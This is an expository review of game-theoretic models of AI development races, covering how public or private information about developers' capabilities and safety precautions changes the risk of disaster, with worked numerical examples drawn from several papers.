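The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states such as Argentina and Brazil have stayed out of a race they would have started far behind. The gap was public and wide, as the model requires. The treaty also rewards restraint with access to civilian technology, and states that violate it risk retaliation. Either incentive could keep a laggard out of the race even if it knew nothing about the leaders' capabilities.

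Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb could be built and about how long it would take. Spending rose sharply, and the Trinity test went ahead in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, and greater enmity would lead to the same cuts in safety as greater decisiveness, so this example can't separate the two effects.

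If races tend to become more decisive as a technology matures, the timing of disclosure matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour making capabilities public early on and keeping them private in the final stages. A government would find this hard to put into practice, because developers can't forget what they learned about their rivals in the early years. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous if developers come to think that a small lead will settle it.

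### Losers and laggards

So far, only the winner's precautions have affected the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running dangerous tests along the way. They give the winner's safety level a weight g, between one half and 1, and the loser's safety level the remaining weight. The chance of avoiding disaster is then

g × s(winner) + (1 − g) × s(loser).

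Each developer now takes fewer precautions, because some of the benefit of precautions comes in races that its rival wins, and it values those races less. Under no information, the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by g + (1 − g)(1 − e), unless it was already capped at full precautions. In the race with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, without luck, giving both developers equal weight cuts safety from 0.80 to 0.44 and raises the risk from 20 to 56 percent.

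When capabilities are private and enmity is below 1, weak developers become more careful, since their precautions matter even if they lose, and moderately capable developers become the most reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the weak developers' added care only partly offsets the incentive to shirk. In their simulations at m = 5 and m = 10, risk rises with the loser's share under public information too.

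A laggard can also be dangerous because it still hopes to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and can always see how much the other knows. In each period, a state can deploy a crude version at once or wait until it can build a safer one. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's crude version has little chance of working, the laggard waits, and the risk is higher once it catches up. But if enmity is high and the crude version has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles by deploying it at once. In that case, the risk falls once the laggard catches up, because it can compete without taking such a gamble.

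This weakens the argument that publication calms rivals who are far apart. A laggard that learns how far behind it is will compete less only if it would rather lose than gamble. The same is true in the race with luck at m = 2, where the equal pair takes full precautions but the weaker member of the unequal pair does not. Stafford and colleagues add that openness may spread the technology itself and turn a harmless laggard into a capable one. They don't compare the risk with what it would be under secrecy, because both states in their model always know each other's position.

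In the race with luck, each developer still chooses only once, and its rival can't see that choice in time to respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave repeated choices to future work. They expect information to play a different role when choices are repeated, because states that can make agreements could base their own conduct on what they see the other side do.

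## The case that revealing safety lowers the risk

Emery-Xu and colleagues, like Armstrong and colleagues, vary what developers know about capability but keep safety choices hidden. The same payoffs and random capabilities can also be used in a model where one developer sees the other's safety level before choosing its own. With two developers and e and μ both at 0.5, this change cuts the disaster risk from 50 percent to about 6 percent when neither developer knows its own or the other's capability. When capabilities are public, it cuts the risk from 67 percent to either 20 percent or 0, depending on which developer chooses first.

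Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate these figures, but they follow from the payoffs in their model. No published model seems to vary both kinds of information within a single race.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), labs choose how much computing power to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the value of all of them. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research adds. In this ideal case, labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In Gan's example with three labs, that pace cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. But publishing findings gives rivals the capability itself, whereas capability transparency only shows them how capable a developer is. Gan notes that monitoring how much computing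 power goes to safety is a different policy, and doesn't model it.

### One race with visible safety

Developer A chooses its safety level first. Developer B sees that level accurately before choosing its own, and neither can change its choice afterwards.

Start with the case in which nobody knows any capability, and suppose A takes full precautions. If B does the same, each wins half the time and B's expected payoff is 0.75. If B drops to 0.908, it wins unless A's capability exceeds its own by more than 0.092, which happens one time in three. B's expected payoff is then

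0.908 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1 × 1/3 = 0.772.

B's best response is a safety level of 1/2 + 1/√6, or about 0.908. Dropping to 0.8 would let B win 82 percent of races, but its payoff would fall to 0.746 because more of its wins would end in disaster. At its best response, B wins 2/3 of races, and each win has a 0.092 chance of disaster. Only B's wins carry any risk, so the overall disaster risk is 2/3 × 0.092, or 6.1 percent.

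A does best by taking full precautions, which gives it a payoff of 0.636. If it chooses 0.75, B chooses 0.70 and A gets 0.514. If it chooses 0.5, B also chooses 0.5 and A gets 0.375, as in the race with hidden choices.

Now suppose both capabilities are public and the stronger developer chooses first. As before, the weaker one undercuts any safety level above Δ/e, where Δ is the stronger developer's lead. Visibility still makes a difference, because the stronger developer can choose to lose by setting its safety level above Δ/e.

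With a lead of 0.1, the stronger developer can win at a safety level of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. If it takes full precautions instead, the weaker developer overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.9. Losing to this rival is worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, to the stronger developer. It therefore takes full precautions and loses, and the disaster risk is 10 percent instead of 80 percent.

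When the stronger developer has a lead of 0.3, winning at a safety level of 0.6 is worth 0.6 to it, and losing to a careful rival is worth only 0.35. It then makes the same choice it would make if nobody could see it, and the risk stays at 40 percent.

The stronger developer begins to prefer a dangerous win to a safe defeat at a lead of e(1 − e)/(1 + e(1 − e)), which is 0.2 when e = 0.5. This makes the risk jump from 20 percent just below that lead to 60 percent just above it. Averaged over all possible pairs, the disaster risk is 20.3 percent. If the stronger developer refused to lose, whatever its payoff, the risk would stay at 66.7 percent.

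In the last case, the weaker developer chooses first. Its rival can always win, and will choose the highest safety level that still lets it win. If the weaker developer has a safety level of 0.3 and is 0.1 behind, the stronger one wins with a safety level just under 0.4. If the weaker one takes full precautions, the stronger one can win with full precautions too. The weaker developer loses either way, but it gets 0.5 if the winner takes full precautions and only 0.2 in the first example. It therefore takes full precautions, and the disaster risk is 0.

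The same calculations at higher enmity give these disaster risks, with μ still at 0.5:

| Capabilities | Whose safety the rival sees first | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any | Neither's | 50% | 72.2% | 75% |
| Nobody knows any | Either one's | 6.1% | 16.8% | 47.8% |
| Public | Neither's | 66.7% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Public | The stronger developer's | 20.3% | 53.7% | 83.3% |
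| Public | The weaker developer's | 0% | 0% | 0% to 83.3% |

Revealing safety never raises the risk in these races, but at e = 1 it may not lower it either. A developer with that much enmity gets nothing from a rival's success, so a stronger developer never chooses to lose. A weaker developer that chooses first will lose anyway and doesn't care how carefully its rival wins, so any safety level is a best response. This is why the last entry is a range.

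Publishing capabilities can also undo much of the benefit of visible safety, depending on which developer chooses first. At e = 0.9, the risk is 16.8 percent when developers know nothing about capability and one sees the other's precautions. If capabilities become public, the risk rises to 53.7 percent when the stronger developer chooses first and falls to 0 when the weaker one does.

The table leaves out the case where each developer privately knows its own capability. In that case, a developer that shows its safety level also reveals something about its capability, so the two kinds of information are harder to separate.

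### When caution invites caution

The fall in risk depends on B becoming more careful when it sees that A is careful. The condition under which B does this is easiest to see at e = 1, when a team gains nothing from a rival's success.

G is B's chance of winning, which is the chance that A's capability exceeds B's by less than s(A) − s(B). Its derivative, g, is the rate at which that chance rises as the difference in safety grows. G is therefore the distribution of the capability gap, and g is its density.

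A tiny cut in safety gains B an amount proportional to g × s(B) and costs it an amount proportional to G. As before, its best response balances the two:

s(B) = G/g.

When A becomes more careful, it also becomes slower, so B wins more often. B then bears the risk of its own shortcuts more often, which is a reason to take fewer of them. But A's extra caution may also change g, and a higher g means that a small cut in safety would win B more races. B becomes more careful overall if G/g rises as the difference in safety grows.

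This is true when G is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of G never bends upwards. The distribution of the gap between two capabilities drawn at random from the same range has this property, and so do the bell curve and the logistic curve that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for luck. Visible safety therefore lowers the risk in their model too. For two equally capable developers with e = 0.9 and public capabilities, letting one see the other's safety level before choosing its own cuts the risk from 56 percent to about 14 percent at a decisiveness of 5, and from 89 percent to about 12 percent at a decisiveness of 20.

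If e is below 1, B has another reason to respond to caution with caution. Its best response becomes

s(B) = (1 − e) × s(A) + G/g.

The first term is what B would get by losing to A. When A is careful, losing to it is less bad, so B has less reason to take risks to win.

Economists call choices like these strategic complements, a term from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985). When one player does more, the other gains more from doing more too. If safety is visible, a developer can take its rival's response into account. Suppose nobody knows either developer's capability, e = μ = 0.5, and both developers start at a safety level of 0.5. If A raises its safety to 0.75 in secret, B stays at 0.5 and A's payoff falls from 0.375 to 0.313. If B can see the increase, it raises its own safety to 0.70 and A's payoff rises to 0.514.

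The same response can also lower safety. Bova and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which each firm's cuts encourage its competitors to make their own. If A visibly chooses 0.25, B's best response is 0.33.

No developer in this race would gain by showing such a low level of safety, but one that underestimates the danger might choose it. Revealing A's choice would then make B less careful, but the disaster risk would rise only slightly, because B would win more often and would still be more careful than A. If A chooses 0.25 but B expects 0.5, and so chooses 0.5 itself, A wins seven races in eight and the disaster risk is 71.9 percent. If B sees A's choice and drops to 0.33, the risk is 72.1 percent.

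If G isn't log-concave, a visible increase in caution can be dangerous. Suppose e = 1 and the race depends on an unsettled technical question:

- If the answer favours B, its lead will be too large for A to overcome with any shortcut.
- If the answer favours A, it will be ahead by somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

The answers are equally likely, and neither developer knows which is right. As long as A's safety level is below 0.9, B takes full precautions and wins half the time. If A also takes full precautions, it becomes so slow that B can win every race by setting its own safety level just under 0.6. B's payoff is then almost 0.6, compared with 0.5 if it took full precautions, so B cuts its safety. Raising A's level from just under 0.9 to 1 therefore raises the disaster risk from about 5 percent to 40 percent. If A understands this, it will stop just below 0.9. But a regulator that required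 full precautions of A alone would make the race more dangerous.

The number of rivals may also matter. Gan considers a lab that commits to slower capability research while its rivals respond as they please. Near a symmetric equilibrium, the rivals slow down too if

prize for winning / value each surviving lab keeps anyway > N(N − 2),

where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize has to be more than three times the value a lab keeps anyway, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Gan's labs hold back on speed and leave their spending on safety unchanged, so the condition doesn't carry over directly to the race of Armstrong and colleagues. It does suggest that results for two developers may be too optimistic for a larger field.

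### The cost of going first

When neither developer knows its own or the other's capability and e = μ = 0.5, both gain if one chooses first and the other sees that choice. The first developer gets 0.64 and the second gets 0.77, compared with 0.375 each when both choose in secret.

But the second developer gets a higher payoff because it sees the first taking full precautions, takes slightly fewer itself, and wins two races in three. Raising enmity to 0.9 makes the difference much larger, with payoffs of 0.24 for the first developer and 0.67 for the second. A developer asked to show its safety level first may reasonably object that this puts it at a disadvantage.

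If each developer waits for the other, neither may end up going first. Suppose each decides separately whether to choose its safety level early or late, and both then learn the timing. If they pick different times, the later one sees the earlier one's choice. If they pick the same time, neither sees the other's choice, and the risk is 50 percent.

This game has two equilibria in which one developer reliably goes first, and each developer prefers the one in which it goes second. In the symmetric equilibrium, each goes early about 40 percent of the time. They pick different times in only 48 percent of races, so the average disaster risk is 29 percent. That is lower than 50 percent, but with visible safety and an agreed order, the risk would have been 6.1 percent. A regulator could set the order by drawing lots. Fudenberg and Koh study a related contest that unfolds over time, in which each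 firm waits for the other to stop.

When one developer is well ahead, public knowledge of capabilities can settle who goes first. Suppose again that e = μ = 0.5, and that the stronger developer leads by 0.3. If the weaker one goes first, both take full precautions. The stronger one wins and gets 1, and the weaker one gets 0.5. If the stronger one goes first, it wins with a safety level of 0.6 and gets 0.6, and the weaker one gets 0.3. Both prefer that the weaker one go first, which brings the risk to 0.

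The two developers agree on who should go first whenever the lead is above 0.2, which is true of 36 percent of pairs. When the lead is smaller, both want to go second. With a lead of 0.1, for example, going second raises the stronger developer's payoff from 0.45 to 1 and the weaker developer's from 0.5 to 0.9. Yet these pairs gain most from having either developer go first, because hidden safety choices are most dangerous in a race between close rivals. With a lead of 0.02, the risk is 96 percent when safety choices are hidden. It falls to about 2 percent if the stronger developer goes first and to 0 if the weaker one does.

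Whether real developers would accept a safe defeat depends on what they think a rival would do with the technology. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls the physicist Arthur Compton's reaction on learning that an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. Compton wrote that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind. Polborn interprets this as putting no value on winning, which corresponds to an enmity of 0. Compton later settled on a limit on the risk of about three in a million, and the project went ahead.

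### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Polborn assumes instead that every developer deploys its technology and that the least careful one determines the chance of catastrophe.

A developer that is more careful than a rival then always gains by loosening its restrictions a little. Its technology becomes stronger, and the risk stays the same because the rival is still less careful. All developers are therefore equally careful in any pure-strategy equilibrium, but there can be many such equilibria. In the worst one, nobody takes any precautions. No developer can do better by taking precautions alone, since the risk would stay the same and the developer would be more likely to lose.

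Visible choices could prevent this outcome. Polborn says in a footnote that if developers chose in turn, only the safest of the equilibria would survive. In one of his examples, two developers value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe (an enmity of about 0.09). The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 percent if the stronger technology has a moderate advantage, and 41.7 percent if the advantage is ten times as large on Polborn's scale. In the worst equilibrium, by contrast, catastrophe can be close to certain if the technology is dangerous enough.

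Visible caution may help even more than the footnote suggests. In the example with a moderate advantage, each developer's expected payoff in the safest equilibrium is −0.02, where losing without a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose the first developer imposes the tightest possible restrictions. The second can then win for certain with a technology only slightly less restricted, so the chance of catastrophe almost disappears. The first developer loses but gets about 0, which is better than −0.02. It would therefore choose to be more careful than in any equilibrium with hidden choices.

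This again relies on a developer that prefers losing a safe race to having an even chance of winning a dangerous one. It also relies on the other developer being able to see the restrictions. If it couldn't see them, it would have no reason to expect them, because a developer whose restrictions are hidden gains by loosening them to match its rival's.

### Precautions that cost no speed

In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, precautions slow the leader down, so visible caution makes overtaking more attractive to its rival.

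*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, describes a race in which visible safety lowers the risk. A leading country decides how much of its output to spend on capability and how much on safety. The follower sees both amounts and then chooses its own. The first country to accumulate enough computing power wins. Safety spending comes out of consumption, so precautions don't slow the leader in the race. If the leader spends more on safety, the follower gains more from conceding but no more from overtaking.

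The leader can therefore discourage the follower from racing by spending more on capability, which makes overtaking more expensive, or more on safety, which makes losing more acceptable. If it advances slowly, it must spend more and more on safety to keep the follower from racing. Currie imagines China demanding extra precautions from the United States in return for not racing. In Currie's numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and computing power costs the follower 1.6 times as much as the leader, a figure based on the American advantage over China. The leader usually chooses levels of capability and safety that leave the follower indifferent between racing and conceding, but the risk is still higher than a social planner would accept.

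The thesis doesn't include a version in which the follower can't see the leader's spending, so it can't measure the effect of visibility. It does show that the response to visible safety depends on what the precautions require. Months of testing before release give a rival time to catch up, whereas a larger safety team may require only money.

Even precautions that don't slow development may encourage developers to go faster. Gan considers a rule that raises the share of computing power every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs take the extra computing power from customer services and raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 53.6 percent, but the faster research offsets part of the benefit. The labs in this example follow a rule rather than choosing their safety level in response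 to what a rival reveals. But if developers can see that the race has become safer, they may see less reason to slow down.

### Secret revisions

The gains from visible safety in a one-shot race all depend on developers keeping to the safety level they have shown. When nobody knows any capability and e = μ = 0.5, A shows full precautions and B responds with a safety level of 0.908. If A can then change its choice in secret, its best response is to cut its safety to 0.83. This raises A's expected payoff from 0.64 to 0.70 and its chance of winning from 33 to 64 percent, but it also raises the disaster risk from 6 to 14 percent.

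That is the outcome if B doesn't expect A to cheat. If B expects cheating, it ignores what A has shown, and both developers choose 0.5, as in the race with hidden safety. The disaster risk is then 50 percent again, and A would have done better to bind itself.

The incentive to cheat is even stronger in the case with no risk. Suppose capabilities are public and the weaker developer, which is 0.2 behind, moves first and shows full precautions. The stronger developer responds with full precautions and expects to win. The weaker developer can win instead by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8 and the disaster risk from 0 to 20 percent. An inspection before the stronger developer chooses would not prevent this unless something also stopped the weaker developer from cutting its precautions afterwards.

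## When capability is itself a choice: watching a rival's pace

A developer that could secretly cut its precautions after an inspection has less reason to do so if its rival keeps watching and can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which two firms keep watching each other's capability and can respond to what they see. Making capability public increased the danger in many of the races modeled by Armstrong and colleagues. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the sooner each firm sees its rival's capability, the easier it is for both to hold back.

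### A race against a rising threshold

In this model, a firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds, which range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Development costs it nothing.

The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. It represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, and neither firm can affect it. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters occur. It is zero until the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and may then increase with that firm's distance above it. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 59 percent over one unit of time and 83 percent over two.

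The firms care only about their own profits, which a disaster permanently ends for both. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Even after the firms pause, a technology above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold rises to its level. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate

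exp(α × A(i) − β × A(j)),

where A(i) is its own capability, A(j) is its rival's, and α is greater than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, an extra unit of capability multiplies a firm's profits by 7.4, and an extra unit for its rival divides them by 2.7. If both firms gain a unit, both earn 2.7 times as much. A firm's payoff is the sum of its future profits, discounted at a rate r and weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened yet.

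Two firms that are level at the threshold can avoid all danger by pacing, which means developing at speed g so that capability never exceeds safety. The term echoes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-maximising firms would pace without a government forcing them to.

The pacing strategy also covers firms that are not level or not at the threshold. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides how far to race before waiting for the other firm, or whether to wait at all. Level firms race while they are below the threshold and pause if they are a little above it. If they are far above it, they keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting for safety.

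### The two cutoffs

The alternative is to race in every situation. Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and is a best response from every possible position. Game theorists call these Markov perfect equilibria. There are three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
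- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation is not.

When the hazard varies with distance above the threshold, these conditions apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give an endless race from the threshold the same value as the varying hazard does.

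The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both pace. Each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β if both race, but at only g(α − β) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate but brings the hazard. If the extra growth is larger than the hazard, racing gives the higher payoff.

A firm that starts level with its rival can secure at least the payoff from joint racing by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival can at most keep up, so it cannot push the firm's profits below what they would be in a joint race. The danger is also the same as in a joint race, because it depends only on the more advanced firm. So when joint racing has a higher payoff than joint pacing, no threat can persuade a firm to pace.

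The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from speed 1 to speed g at the threshold, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α and the danger disappears. The rival's capability is the same either way, so β drops out. When the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader is better off slowing down for a while, even though its rival will use the time to catch up. A firm that is level or behind cannot remove the danger by slowing down, because its rival would still be above the threshold.

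With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Per unit of current profit, permanent pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4, while an endless race at a hazard of λ = 0.9 is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ) ≈ 0.345. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but racing is still an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh show why with an example in which the leader is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader races, it gets 0.345. If it paces until the rival catches up and both then race, it gets 0.340, because it has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. But if both firms pace once they are level, their formula gives the leader 0.370. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what its rival will do after seeing it slow down.

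### A lead built in secret

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn about progress late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a monitoring lag, L. A firm's new capability becomes visible after L units of time, when the firm deploys it. The capability also begins to earn profits and create danger at that point.

The lag affects the firms' incentives only through information, even though it delays profits, danger and the rival's response. It delays profits and danger by the same amount whether a firm races or paces, so once both are discounted to the same date, only the delay in the rival's response affects the comparison between racing and pacing.

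To sustain pacing, each firm can develop at speed g until it departs from that speed itself or sees any sign that its rival has. From then on, it always races.

Suppose one firm secretly starts racing. For L units of time, its rival continues at speed g, and the gap between them grows at the rate 1 − g. When the rival finds out, it races too, but neither firm can go faster than speed 1, so the cheater permanently keeps a lead of L(1 − g). Its profits are then exp(β(1 − g)L) times what they would have been in a level race, as long as no disaster happens.

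When the hazard is below the lower of the two earlier cutoffs, pacing fails whatever the lag, because a cheater would do better than if it had paced even if its rival responded immediately. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a player would not gain from cheating even if its rival never responded. Between the cutoffs, only a quick enough response deters cheating. If the hazard doesn't exceed the upper cutoff at any distance, there is a longest lag, L*, at which pacing can survive.

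Fudenberg and Koh publish no numerical example of L*, but it is easy to calculate from their formula if the hazard is constant above the threshold. With the same values of α, β, r and g, the payoff from cheating is

1/(1.5 + λ) − exp(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

The longest lag is the one that makes this equal to 0.4, the payoff from pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.395 if the lag is 0.5 and 0.403 if the lag is 0.7. The two payoffs are equal at a lag of 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, they are equal at a lag of only 0.09. The same calculation gives these results for other hazards:

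| Hazard above the threshold | Cheating, if the rival responds at once | Cheating, if the rival never responds | Longest lag for pacing (L*) | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.385 | Any | – |

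Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest lag about seven times as long, so firms that expect less danger need much faster news about each other. The longest lag also grows when firms are more patient. At a hazard of 0.9, it rises from 0.61 to 0.98 if r falls from 3 to 2.

These lags can't be converted into months. With a discount rate of 3, a firm values a profit one unit of time from now at only 5 percent of the same profit today, so the unit must be very long. The example shows how the longest lag depends on the hazard, but a regulator can't use it to decide how often to inspect an AI company. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by embedding evaluators in the company.

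### Capability as a record of restraint

In the races modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, developers do not choose their capability, so from published capabilities a developer learns only how hard its rival will be to beat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm already knows its rival's starting capability. When the firm sees the rival's current capability, it can work out how fast the rival has been going and speed up in response. The rival expects this, so it has a reason to go slowly.

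Going slowly is also the only precaution a firm can take in this model. Watching capability is therefore a form of safety transparency.

At a hazard of 0.9, visibility helps only when the firms can act on what they see. Suppose that both firms must fix their speeds for the whole race at the start, but can always see each other's capabilities. If one firm has committed to pacing, the other gets 0.417 from racing and only 0.4 from pacing. It therefore races, since its rival can see this but cannot respond. With speeds fixed, permanent pacing would be an equilibrium only at hazards of 1 or more.

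So whether information about a rival can encourage restraint depends on whether it reveals a choice that others can respond to, regardless of whether it is labelled "safety" or "capability". Knowing a rival's endowment can still lower the risk in other ways, such as by leading a developer that is far behind to concede. But revealing an endowment cannot reward a developer for holding back, because the developer never chose it.

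In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that these safety measures won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. This fits the idea that the label matters less than how rivals respond, but it isn't a strong test. The labs in Gan's model each choose one constant level of research for the whole race, so they couldn't respond to a rival's restraint even if they saw it. The accord also doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results.

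A record of capability is useful only if rivals read it often enough. Suppose deployment is immediate but a firm reports its capability only once per unit of time. The firm could race for half of that time and pause for the other half. With g = 0.5, it would end level with the threshold, and its report would be the same as if it had paced throughout. But before then it would have been as much as 0.25 above the threshold, and at a hazard of 0.9 both firms would have faced a 59 percent chance of disaster.

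### Head starts and eager firms

In the lag analysis, the two firms start level and have identical profits and speed limits. Pacing is harder to begin when one firm has a known head start. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and no monitoring lag, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that a leader at the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is at most about 0.29. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.04. A leader further ahead than this races forever under the pacing strategy, even though it knows that its rival would pace once they were level.

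The head start is fixed at the outset, and later monitoring doesn't change it. Both firms know its size from the beginning, so the model doesn't show whether they would be safer not knowing it. It does suggest that visible capability helps rivals most when they are close, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' races, publishing capabilities harmed close rivals most.

Firms that start too late have a similar problem. Suppose two level firms are already above the threshold, again with a constant hazard of 0.9. They will pause to let safety catch up only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold. An eighth of a unit of racing is enough to take them from the threshold to that point. Beyond it, the pacing strategy itself is to race.

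The firms may also differ in how much they gain from progress. Fudenberg and Koh extend the analysis to more general profits, without a monitoring lag, for cases in which the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. If the firms punish any departure with endless racing, permanent pacing works only if each firm prefers it to a joint race at every point, so a single eager firm can prevent it. If α is 3 for one firm and 2 for the other, with a hazard of 0.9 and everything else as before, the eager firm gets 0.5 from pacing and 0.526 from racing. Its rival has no threat that would stop it from racing, even if the rival can observe every step.

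### If firms had to choose safety research too

The threshold rises by itself, so neither firm has to decide how much to spend on safety research. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that paces gives up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.6. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing could then be sustained with any lag, rather than only with lags of up to 0.09. But faster progress does not necessarily eliminate the racing equilibrium. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close g gets to 1.

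In Gan's model, by contrast, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, as they do when a rule makes them spend more on it. A 25 percent increase in productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their original pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. The labs have no way to reward each other for going slowly, so better safety research mainly makes speed less dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that race already go at full speed, so they cannot speed up.

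If firms had to produce the safety research themselves, each would have to watch how much its rival contributed to safety as well as how fast its rival's capability advanced. Otherwise, a firm could keep to the agreed pace while leaving the research to its rival, which would benefit from the same threshold. If both did this and g fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the lower cutoff would rise to 0.7, and firms facing a hazard of 0.6 would no longer be willing to pace.

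### Racing as a self-fulfilling expectation

A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. If each firm expects the other to race, a clearer view of the other's progress only confirms that expectation. The benefit of visible capability therefore depends on the firms expecting restraint from each other, or on someone helping them coordinate.

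In the lag analysis, racing can survive at hazards above the upper cutoff, where racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, because Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker equilibrium requirement there. Each firm's strategy only has to be a best response to what the other plans to do, while the upper cutoff relies on subgame perfection, which also covers positions in which a firm is ahead. If the firms start level and one is sure to race, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone, so it races as well. The same would be true with no lag, so the survival of racing at high hazards is not evidence that the lag causes it.

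Under this stricter requirement, and with no lag, a visible pause can help a firm escape a race. If one firm pauses and the other races on, the racing firm is alone above the threshold and can end the danger by waiting. It has a reason to wait because a disaster would destroy its profits too, so the paused firm is safer. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to calculate a minimum payoff that every firm can secure by pausing, provided r > α and g > 0.5. If this minimum is higher than the payoff from a joint race, the firms won't race forever. It also limits the probability of a disaster by any given date, but doesn't reduce it to zero.

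Visibility can also sustain arrangements that are more dangerous than pacing. When future profits are valuable enough (r + λ < α, which is not the case in the numerical example), Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns. One races while the other waits, then they swap. If either saw the other depart from this schedule, it would race forever. Both firms earn more than they would from pacing, because each profits greatly from its periods in the lead. But the first turn already takes the leader above the threshold, whereas pacing would have been completely safe.

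## When rivals watch for each other to stop: delay and distrust

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume whenever they like. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm chooses only when to stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. A rival can rely more on a visible stop than on a visible pause, because the firm can't reverse a stop. Yet in some cases disaster becomes more likely when firms learn of each other's stops sooner.

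Fudenberg and Koh start from remarks that two AI executives made in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei would also prefer a pause by everyone, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

### One irreversible decision

Two firms start with equal capability, and each advances at the same fixed speed until it stops. A firm's capability is therefore measured by the time it has spent in the race. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and it keeps earning them after it stops.

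As in the pacing race, a disaster ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm and never falls as that firm's capability rises. If two equally advanced firms are racing and one stops, the hazard is just as great as before until the other stops too.

In their August 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Koh defend assuming that stopping is permanent by citing the cost of rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisational capacity. This is plausible for a firm that closes its development programme, but less so for one that suspends a training run.

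### A ceiling on the race

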